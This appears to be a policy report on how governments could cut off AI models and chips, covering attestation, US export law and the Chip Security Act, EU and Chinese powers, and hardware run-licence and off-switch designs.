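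The argument is weaker for a protected model on the hospital's own server, where the developer would have to withhold the key and wait for a restart. Suppose the June controls had applied to such a model for the same 18 days, and that the server restarts at random once every 60 days on average. The chance that the hospital would have lost the model is:

1 − e^(−18/60) ≈ 26%

About three in four hospitals in this position would have had no interruption. A permanent cut-off, like the one at Amsterdam Trade Bank, would eventually have interrupted all of them.

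The government might also have had a stronger legal case. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, because weights are the technology itself. A developer that sends encrypted weights abroad and then releases the key has arguably exported the model in a way that a developer offering it online has not. Moving a protected model onto the hospital's premises therefore slows a cut-off but may make it easier to justify in court.

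Attestation could also make a cut-off more precise. Anthropic shut out US citizens along with foreigners because it couldn't tell them apart, and the shutdown was so broad that a customer sued and the security industry protested. A key broker that identifies individual machines could refuse keys to one hospital, or to every server registered to customers in one country, and keep serving the rest. Fewer people would complain about such an order, so a government might find it easier to give and to maintain.

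Control over accounts therefore explains the known cases better than any prediction about attestation. But nearly all of those cases involve services that had an account to close, so they are not evidence of what a government would do about a protected model that already runs abroad. NVIDIA's reference architecture for such models reached general release only in May 2026, so governments have had little time to act and probably few targets.

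### Cut-offs that nobody reports

Only publicised cut-offs can be counted. Anthropic announced the June order the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The disputes over Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara went to court, and staff at the International Criminal Court talked to a reporter. In each case, someone had a reason to speak and an audience. A small company that lost its cloud account after a private letter to its supplier might have neither, so its case could go unreported.

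The record also leaves out threats that worked. If a supplier drops a customer to avoid an order, or a developer quietly delays a model, the government never has to issue anything a journalist could find. OpenAI disclosed the request about GPT-5.6, but another company might have blamed a technical problem. Orders that a government considered and abandoned are also missing, so officials may look more willing to act than they are.

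For these reasons, the table can't show how often cut-offs happen. Nobody knows what share of them become public. Six cases would mean 12 in total if half did, and 120 if one in 20 did. The durations aren't representative either, because a customer with the money to sue is more likely to appear in the news and probably more likely to get its service back. Unreported cut-offs may therefore last longer.

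A cut-off through attestation would be especially easy to miss, because the customer could mistake it for an ordinary outage. Suppose k such cut-offs had happened and each had a chance p of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stayed hidden is:

(1 − p)^k

If each cut-off using attestation had a 20% chance of becoming known, the chance that three would all stay unknown would be about 51%. The lack of a known case is therefore fair evidence that governments don't use attestation routinely, but poor evidence that none has ever tried.

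Chipmakers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many government requests they receive to revoke certificates or refuse service, and how many they carry out. Anthropic was able to describe its order within hours of receiving it, so companies that receive such letters aren't always prevented from discussing them.

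## What the law lets governments require of chipmakers, cloud providers and users

The Commerce Department relied on US export law for the letter that took Fable 5 offline. It is less clear whether the department could use the same law to make NVIDIA stop answering a hospital's attestation requests. Export rules mainly cover goods, software and technical information, and an answer about a certificate is not clearly any of these.

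### How far US export rules reach

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, contain the detailed rules. Section 734.3 covers everything in the United States, certain foreign products, and American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world. Section 734.9 adds products that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, including advanced chips from Taiwan. BIS kept the worldwide scope of this provision when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

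The rules still apply after a chip's first sale. If a German hospital sells a GPU to a clinic, the sale is an "in-country transfer" when the clinic is across town and a reexport when it is abroad. Whether the hospital needs a licence depends on the chip's classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

The US licence requirement for advanced computing items depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It applies to headquarters in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A sale to a German clinic therefore wouldn't normally require a licence, but a sale to the German subsidiary of a Chinese bank would.

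Software updates can need a licence too. In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American items. It then issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep sending software updates and patches for Huawei's existing networks and phones. Suppliers would not have needed this permission if the rules didn't cover updates. The temporary licence expired in August 2020.

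### How quickly a duty can change

A rule covering every company can take effect almost as fast as a letter to a single company, because BIS can bring an interim final rule into force before taking public comments. It filed the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also suspend a rule. In September 2025, it extended some of its restrictions on listed organisations to their affiliates. In November, it suspended this change until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension" (BIS, 2025). A chip supplier therefore had to check its customers' ownership in October 2025, could stop a few weeks later, and would have to find out a year later whether the requirement had returned.

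An agency's practice sometimes differs from its written rules. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights, in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, in the meantime, companies were unsure which parts were still valid.

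### Whether an attestation answer is an export

BIS is not publicly known to have applied export rules to certificate status, reference values or attestation results. The table lists the closest regulatory category for each item a protected model may need.

| Item | Closest category | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or driver update | Software | Whether this customer needs a licence |
| Reference values | Technology, or published information outside the rules | Whether a list of hashes is "necessary" to operate a GPU |
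| Certificate status | A service | Whether the rules cover an answer that transfers no software or technology |
| Model's decryption key | Access information | Whether the model itself needs a licence |

Export controls apply most clearly to firmware, because it is software and the Huawei licence shows that BIS treats updates as controllable. Most customers don't need a licence for an ordinary update. But if BIS put a hospital on the Entity List, NVIDIA would probably have to stop sending it new drivers, because most listings cover every item subject to the export regulations, including items that are otherwise unrestricted.

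Reference values are harder to classify. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production, operation or repair of an item, among other activities. A GPU can calculate without reference values, so they are arguably not necessary for its operation. But under NVIDIA's architecture, a protected model can't start without them, which supports the opposite reading.

NVIDIA could also argue that it has published the values, since the EAR exclude most information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. But NVIDIA limits requests made without an access key, which weakens that argument. Even if the values count as technology, the strictest chip controls concern development and production, so whether they do matters most for customers already on a restricted list.

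A certificate-status answer reveals almost nothing about how a chip works and is better described as a service. The EAR restrict services only in certain situations. For example, General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2, forbids a company to sell, finance, transport "or otherwise service" an item that it knows was exported illegally. If NVIDIA knew that a particular GPU had been smuggled, answering queries about that GPU's certificate might count as servicing it. The hospital bought its GPU legally, so this prohibition would not apply.

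Sanctions would be a simpler basis for an order, because they usually cover services as well as goods. If the United States sanctioned a hospital, NVIDIA would probably close the hospital's account, as Microsoft did with Amsterdam Trade Bank. NVIDIA's lawyers wouldn't need to decide whether a certificate-status answer counted as technology.

Export rules are also better suited to stopping a supplier from answering than to making it revoke a certificate. They mostly forbid transactions without a licence, whereas revocation is an action the supplier would have to take. BIS could perhaps make revocation a condition of NVIDIA's licences for future sales, but this is untested. The difference matters because stored answers help a deployer more if NVIDIA stops answering than if it revokes a certificate.

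The regulations are more definite about decryption keys. Under section 734.18, sending software or technology abroad with end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if it meets certain conditions. Under section 734.19, someone who would need a licence to transfer the software also needs one to hand over its decryption key, if they know the key will give access to it. The developer of a protected model might therefore be free to send the encrypted weights to the hospital but need a licence to release the key.

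A developer needs a licence to release a key only if the weights themselves are controlled. The AI Diffusion Rule created a category for certain model weights, but BIS removed that category in November 2026, so most developers probably don't need a licence today to release a key to a German hospital. Even without that category, the department could send a developer another letter like the disputed one in June.

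### The remote access rule

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips may still be able to rent them in another country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

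Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. NVIDIA's published speeds give a TPP of about 15,800 for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200, so the threshold in GPUs is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A Chinese hospital group that rented 64 H100s in Malaysia would use less than a tenth of this amount. The threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres that share resources and balance work as one system, so a cloud company can't avoid the rule by splitting a large customer's work between two of them. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as important subjects for public comment.

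The rule regulates the movement and use of the chips rather than each remote session, so it avoids the old dispute about whether using a computer over the internet is an export. A change of use after delivery can also require a licence, even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A neocloud that bought 1,000 B200s for European customers would have to consider the rule before renting most of them to a Chinese company.

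In practice, a provider has to check at least four things:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- how much computing power covered customers will receive
- whether its sites count as linked
- whether any of these facts have changed since it received the chips

Under the EAR, knowledge of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore can't protect itself by not asking. Attestation would help little, because a GPU's certificate doesn't identify the customer or its parent company.

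Data centres that already provided this much computing power to covered customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions could limit their future supply of chips, but the rule does not provide for disabling the chips they already have. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so some providers may face questions about past conduct.

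The same package requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. A European cloud company could therefore need a licence for chips going to its Malaysian data centre when an American competitor there does not. A hospital in Malaysia that wanted a reliable supply of new GPUs might reasonably prefer the American provider, even though its system would then be subject to US law in another way.

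### What the Chip Security Act would require

Unlike the remote access rule, which is already law, the Chip Security Act is still a bill. Its sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga, announced in *UNANIMOUS* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it by 42 votes to 0. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) dates the vote to 26 March 2026 and says the bill aims to help ensure that the most sensitive American technology "goes where it's supposed to."

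The committee's text defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The definition covers location checks, periodic inspections at the user's site, and what the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) calls "legal attestations". These are a company's formal statements that its chips are accounted for, not statements signed by a chip.

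Huizenga offered a revised version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Several of its provisions are softer than those in the committee's text.

| Provision | Committee text, March 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for exported chips to have a mechanism | One year after enactment | One year after enactment |
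| Extent of the duty | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as it matches the Commerce Secretary's own recommendations |
| Reporting a failed check or tampering | The final rule must include this duty | The final rule may include this duty |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Optional, within two years of an assessment | Optional, within two years of an assessment |
| Government record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

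If the reporting duty remains, a company would have to inform BIS when a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. The company would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It could therefore have to report a GPU that had spent a month being repaired, even though nobody had smuggled it.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms isn't due until two years after enactment, and the Secretary then has up to two more years to require them. A buyer may have replaced the chips by then. Supporters of a slower process can reply that a rushed mechanism could fail on legitimate customers' machines, and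 the June text requires extensive consultation with industry and outside experts.

The amendment would allow different mechanisms for different regions and companies. One option is a periodic statement from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. American cloud companies could probably provide these statements easily, while a European hospital with its own server might have to accept inspections or timed location messages.

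The amendment applies only to data-centre chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. It excludes CPUs and would impose no requirements on chips in the United States. It doesn't clearly cover a GPU that has been in a German hospital for years and isn't changing hands.

### Whether the bill would allow a kill switch

The core duty in both versions is to verify whether a chip has been diverted, which a company can do without being able to switch the chip off. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

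Someone worried about remote control could point out that "does not direct" is weaker than "forbids". The amendment also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. The Secretary would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including methods of preventing unauthorised use as well as detecting diversion, and could later require mechanisms the assessment identified. A future Secretary might argue that a run licence on a chip was one of those mechanisms.

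That argument would be weak. The examples in the amendment's definition all concern showing where chips are, and a court would probably ask why Congress had named kill switches in a limiting clause if the Secretary could require them anyway. But a deployer might struggle to get a court to consider that question, because the amendment adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts most decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. The bill is best read as neither requiring a kill switch nor clearly prohibiting one. Congress could settle the point by changing "direct" to "authorise".

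The bill is more likely to affect supply. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to deny more export licences under the bill. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of only 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. So few extra staff could hardly monitor every exported chip directly, so BIS would have to rely mainly on companies' own checks.

### The bill's position in December 2026

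Supporters decided to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to include three export-control measures aimed at China. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text, which ran to more than 4,000 pages, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) said the House could vote that week.

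Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the negotiated bill. The article, from a Swedish site, was machine-written from other outlets' reports. It is a weak source on its own, but Shepardson and Freifeld also report three chip measures. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers, so neither the March text nor the June amendment is law. The negotiated wording may differ from both.

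### What the European Commission can restrict

A deployer's own government can stop a system too. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it ask the provider to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

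The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include "disabling the use" of one that deployers already have. It doesn't separately define the recall of a model, so it is unsettled whether the Commission could require a developer to disable copies already running in hospitals. If it could, a developer of protected models could easily comply by refusing new keys to European customers. The developer of an open-weight model could remove the files from its website but couldn't delete the copies hospitals had already downloaded.

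Keeping every key in Europe would therefore protect the hospital from some foreign orders but make a European order easier to enforce. The procedure would probably be less abrupt than in June, because the Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, though the Act doesn't require one. The order would go to the provider instead of the hospital, so to challenge it in the EU's courts, the hospital would normally have to show that the order concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult for one customer among many.

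The Commission has had this power for four months and is not publicly known to have used it to restrict a model. A fine could stop a model only indirectly, by putting pressure on its provider, and a provider with no staff or assets in Europe might decide not to pay.

### China's limits on foreign chips

China has already used its powers against foreign hardware. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the government review purchases by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. After a review in May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China told these operators to stop buying from Micron, an American memory maker. In July 2025, it summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any.

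Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips in new projects. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The government had not published this guidance, so its scope is uncertain and companies may have received different instructions.

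Even when the United States allows a chip to be exported to China, the Chinese government could still tell a data centre there not to use it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to export certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions limit total shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. They also require the receiving company to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

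American law can still apply to buyers who choose Chinese chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips without authorisation could violate General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology in breach of export rules. If a bank outside both countries used these chips, China's government could control the issuer of their certificates, and the US government could object to the bank using them at all.

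## What design studies say about chips that need permission to run

A government that objects to how someone is using a chip normally has to find the chip or order a company to act against the chip's owner. A chip with a run licence would stop by itself unless an authority kept renewing the licence. No AI accelerator on sale is known to work this way, so the evidence consists of designs, simulations and arguments.

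### How a run licence works

In attestation, a chip proves something to an outside party. With a run licence, the outside party also has to prove something to the chip:

1. The chip issues its identity and a fresh random number. The owner forwards them to the authority over a network or, at an offline site, on a storage device.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the chip's identity, the random number, and an allowance of use or an expiry date.
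3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into it. It also checks the identity and the number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one to another chip.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

The authority switches off a licensed chip by not renewing its license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. An owner who blocked messages to a licensed chip would also block its renewals, so the chip would still stop.

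The sample licence that Petrie (2024) gives in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* allows 10^15 clock cycles, the basic steps in which a chip works. On a GPU that runs at 2 billion cycles per second, it lasts:

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

Suppose the hospital's GPU renews its licence every two days, and each renewal refills the meter. On day 4, the authority refuses.

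| Day | Event | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First licence | 5.8 days |
| 2 | Renewal | 5.8 days |
| 4 | Authority refuses | 3.8 days |
| 7.8 | GPU stops | None |

A restart could stop the GPU sooner, because some designs reset the meter to zero when the power goes off. If the server restarts at random once every 60 days on average, the chance of a restart in those 3.8 days is about 6%. The hospital could protect itself by storing spare licences, if the design allows this, but a smuggler could also store them, and ten would run a diverted GPU for 58 days. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

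### From a firmware update to a sealed box

The quickest design to implement puts the licence check in the chip's firmware. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could receive the feature within a year. The chip would need to reject unsigned firmware, block downgrades to older versions and have some memory that its owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product documents suggest that the H100 has all three features.

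In the simplest design, the chip records each used licence by permanently setting a bit, and it may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. With 100 bits and a five-year life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, so the authority couldn't stop the chip quickly. Using a fresh random number each time removes this limit, but the chip then has to contact the authority whenever it starts.

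Firmware also gives an attacker one main check to defeat. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block issues its own random number, checks its own licence and controls some essential operation, such as routing data. An owner who wanted to unlock the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

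The blocks would be harder to remove than firmware, but also harder to repair. A design flaw could stop legitimate work, and if the authority lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would never run again. Each renewal would also send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which the operator of an isolated data centre might not want to allow.

In a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could report facts about the work, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable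 the chip.

A flexHEG doesn't have to include an off-switch. It could be designed to report only, to enforce a fixed set of rules, or to require a licence to run. Its designers also describe a baseline that would keep working after a licence expired, which might allow small clusters or particular models that an authority had irrevocably approved. A hospital could then lose permission to train new models but still read scans with an approved one. The designers consider a baseline technically very challenging, partly because if it contained a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a fix.

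### What anyone has built

| Part | Status | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and protection against older versions | In chips on sale | In use |
| Paid licences that unlock some processor features | Sold as Intel On Demand | In use |
| Run licence in firmware | Proposed | Within a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate |
| Gradual slowing of an AI chip | Simulated | No chip built |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuit design on paper | Needs research and development |
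| FlexHEG | Proposed | Could take several years |
| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Proposed | Speculative, with no prototype |

The ratings for off-switches and joint control come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms. The review uses "requires R&D" for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If the firms began today, the hardware would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

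*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel On Demand as a useful precedent because it shows that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a digital licence. But Intel's customers are buying extra features for a processor that already works, so they have much less reason to attack the lock than a smuggler whose whole shipment is useless unless the lock is broken.

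In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated the last step, in which the chip slows down. They modelled an NVIDIA A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran calculations from language models. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, so the same work could take up to five times as long. The new speed settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. A hospital might prefer the slowdown to a complete stop, although an emergency department could find it almost as bad.

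Ma and colleagues designed the mechanism to restrain a dangerous AI model and assumed that nobody could alter the chip's circuits. Their simulation therefore supports the claim that a chip could slow down precisely, but it doesn't test whether an owner could remove the restriction. Preventing removal is the harder problem, since laboratory researchers have compromised confidential computing with cheap equipment.

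### The case for putting permission in the chip

Export controls become much weaker once a chip leaves the exporter. A location check can show that a GPU may be in the wrong country, but someone still has to find it. A smuggled GPU that needs a licence to run would stop within days unless the licence was renewed, even if nobody knew where the GPU was. The smuggler could apply for renewals under a false name, but an inspector could end the renewals after visiting the supposed site and finding the GPU missing.

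O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government with reliable controls on chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries, though they think it would want to be very confident before removing existing bans. A hospital in a country that can't import advanced GPUs today might accept a licence requirement to get them.

The same technology could support an agreement between rival states to limit dangerous AI. Each would want to know the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a state could hide chips by claiming to have lost them. If the other parties could verify that nobody was issuing licences for the missing chips, the loss would matter less.

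The study also models when a state would keep such an agreement. If keeping it is worth 1, cheating first doesn't pay when:

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

Here W is the value of winning an AI race, D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If W is 1.5 and P is 75%, D has to exceed about 11%, which the study rounds to 10%. The model makes the strong assumption that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, but it shows why early detection helps. Detecting cheating early reduces the cheater's head start and therefore P.

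This argument more clearly supports chips that report than chips that stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If a state is caught cheating on a verification agreement, the others can respond immediately. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own could race ahead while everyone else's remained locked.

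Verification might not need special AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using commercially available equipment such as optical splitters. The complete system is still a concept. If it worked, inspectors could later check what a data centre had done without gaining the power to switch it off.

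Run licences have a stronger advantage against people who don't fear punishment, such as terrorists, or who can't be found. Even in these cases, they would not cover chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any such system during a long transition. A chip also can't detect a user's purpose, such as whether someone searching for software flaws plans to repair or exploit them.

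### NVIDIA's objection and the Clipper chip

NVIDIA argued against kill switches in August 2025, when some US policymakers were proposing built-in controls. It said such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It added that its GPUs are used in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar, so a mistaken shutdown could endanger people with no connection to advanced AI research.

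The company's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted communications but let the government recover the keys. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt a call alone. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. O'Gara and colleagues report that concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept the chips from being widely adopted.

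Clipper is a good warning about public trust and about controls that fail against the people they target, but it is a less exact guide to the technical risk. A thief could use Clipper's stored keys to decrypt private conversations, but could use a run licence's signing key only to unlock chips, not to read anyone's data. The danger to a compliant hospital is a missing signature. An attacker who destroyed the signing keys, or blocked renewals for longer than the allowance lasted, could stop every chip that depended on them.

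Some of NVIDIA's argument is about secret backdoors, and the published designs aren't secret. FlexHEG's designers want the whole system to be open to inspection. But NVIDIA also makes a comparison with a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. That objection still applies to a published design, because a driver who knows about the remote control can't prevent the dealer from using it.

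### What joint signing changes

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how people could govern AI agents, calls the licence signing key "the locus of governance authority". Supporters of run licences propose dividing that authority among several governments or regulators. In k-of-n signing, n parties each have a key, and the chip accepts a licence only if at least k of them have signed it.

The choice of k matters because permission and refusal work in opposite directions. The number of parties that must refuse in order to stop a chip is:

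n − k + 1

The table gives the results for five parties. The last column assumes that each party's signing service works 99% of the time and that failures are independent.

| Signatures required | Refusals that stop the chip | Stolen keys that unlock it | Time when enough services work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.999% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 95.1% |

A hospital worried about a foreign cut-off would want one signature to be enough, since all five governments would then have to agree to stop its chips. A government worried about smuggling would want all five signatures to be required, so that one careless or friendly signatory couldn't license a smuggler alone. Requiring three is a compromise, but three closely allied governments could still stop the hospital's chips by refusing to sign.

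Joint signing therefore addresses part of NVIDIA's objection, because no single authority controls whether the chips run. It also removes the single point of failure, unless every signature is required. Clipper's keys were also split, but between two agencies of the US government, which did little to reassure foreigners. The signing parties would need to be legally and politically independent of each other, as well as hold separate keys.

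They would also need to control the chip's firmware. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. NVIDIA could release a version that accepted one government's signature instead of three, and its own government could order it to. The embedded design avoids this by wiring the public keys permanently into the circuit. But nobody could then replace a key in existing chips after a theft, or remove a signatory that had left the agreement.

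FlexHEG's rules could create a similar veto. In its basic configuration, every approving state must sign a rule change, and each version expires after a set time, such as three months. If negotiations failed, all the devices would lock. The designers therefore let a majority extend the old version. Without this option, a state that had found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

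### Who commands the machine

The underlying dispute predates AI accelerators. In 2003, technology companies were promoting "trusted computing", which would let a PC prove to others what software it was running. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that this would transfer ultimate control of the PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. For instance, a company could refuse to deal with any machine that ran a competitor's program, and the owner could not hide that the program was running.

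The same year, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a remedy called owner override. An owner physically present at the computer could make it sign any statement they chose, even a false one. The owner would still get an accurate report, which could help them detect a virus, and the virus couldn't use the override remotely. But an outside company could no longer use the computer's signed statements against its owner.

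An override protects owners by letting them give false reports about their own machines, which also defeats enforcement against them. A regulator most needs an accurate report when the owner would prefer to give a false one. If an owner could refill a run licence's meter by pressing a button in person at the server, a smuggler could do the same, because the chip can't distinguish a smuggler from a hospital in an emergency.

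Owner override also has a drawback for tenants. Anderson and Schoen were mainly thinking of a person with a PC, who is normally both its owner and its user. But if the hospital rents its server, the cloud company is the owner, and an override that protects the company from outsiders would also let it misrepresent to the hospital the software that handles the patients' scans.

Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course they call binding commitments. An owner would choose to lock its devices to certain rules for a fixed period and couldn't reverse the choice early. Two rival laboratories could make the same commitment to each other without giving a regulator a permanent off-switch. The owner still makes the initial choice, but a hospital that couldn't buy any GPU without accepting the commitment would have little choice.

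### Whether NVIDIA's chips already have such a control

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 and asked it to explain the alleged security risks of its H20 chip and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited laws on network security, data security and personal information. It also mentioned calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act.

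The Chinese regulator's most serious allegation was that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "mature", according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*. The regulator is not publicly known to have named those experts or published a test of the H20 chip. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports.

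The technical literature supports NVIDIA more than the regulator. Ansari, writing about eight months later, found that hardware off-switches still needed research and development. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, say even the H100 has no built-in capability for hardware-level oversight. These researchers could not rule out a secret feature, but unlike NVIDIA, they had no product to defend.

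The regulator may also have had other motives. The summons came about two weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed people, reports that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work. China wants to develop its own chip industry, so it might have discouraged purchases anyway. The episode still lends some support to NVIDIA's warning about lost trust, because even a proposal for tracking gave a foreign regulator grounds for suspicion.

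An owner who doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA's word can test for some kinds of control but not others.

| Possible control | What an owner can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that expires | Run the GPU offline for longer than the suspected period | Whether a longer period exists |
| A remote stop command | Keep the GPU away from outside networks | Whether files or updates brought in from outside could carry a command |
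| A stop date hidden in the firmware | Little, without readable firmware | Whether the date exists |
| A lock added by a later update | Refuse the update | How long the system can safely go without security fixes |

The first test is the most reassuring. NVIDIA supports sites with no outside connection, and their operators would quickly notice a GPU that needed permission every week. A GPU set to stop in 2030 would be much harder to detect. Monfared and colleagues show that an outsider can estimate how busy a GPU is by sending it calculations and timing the answers, without trusting its firmware. This method could reveal a slowdown only after it began.

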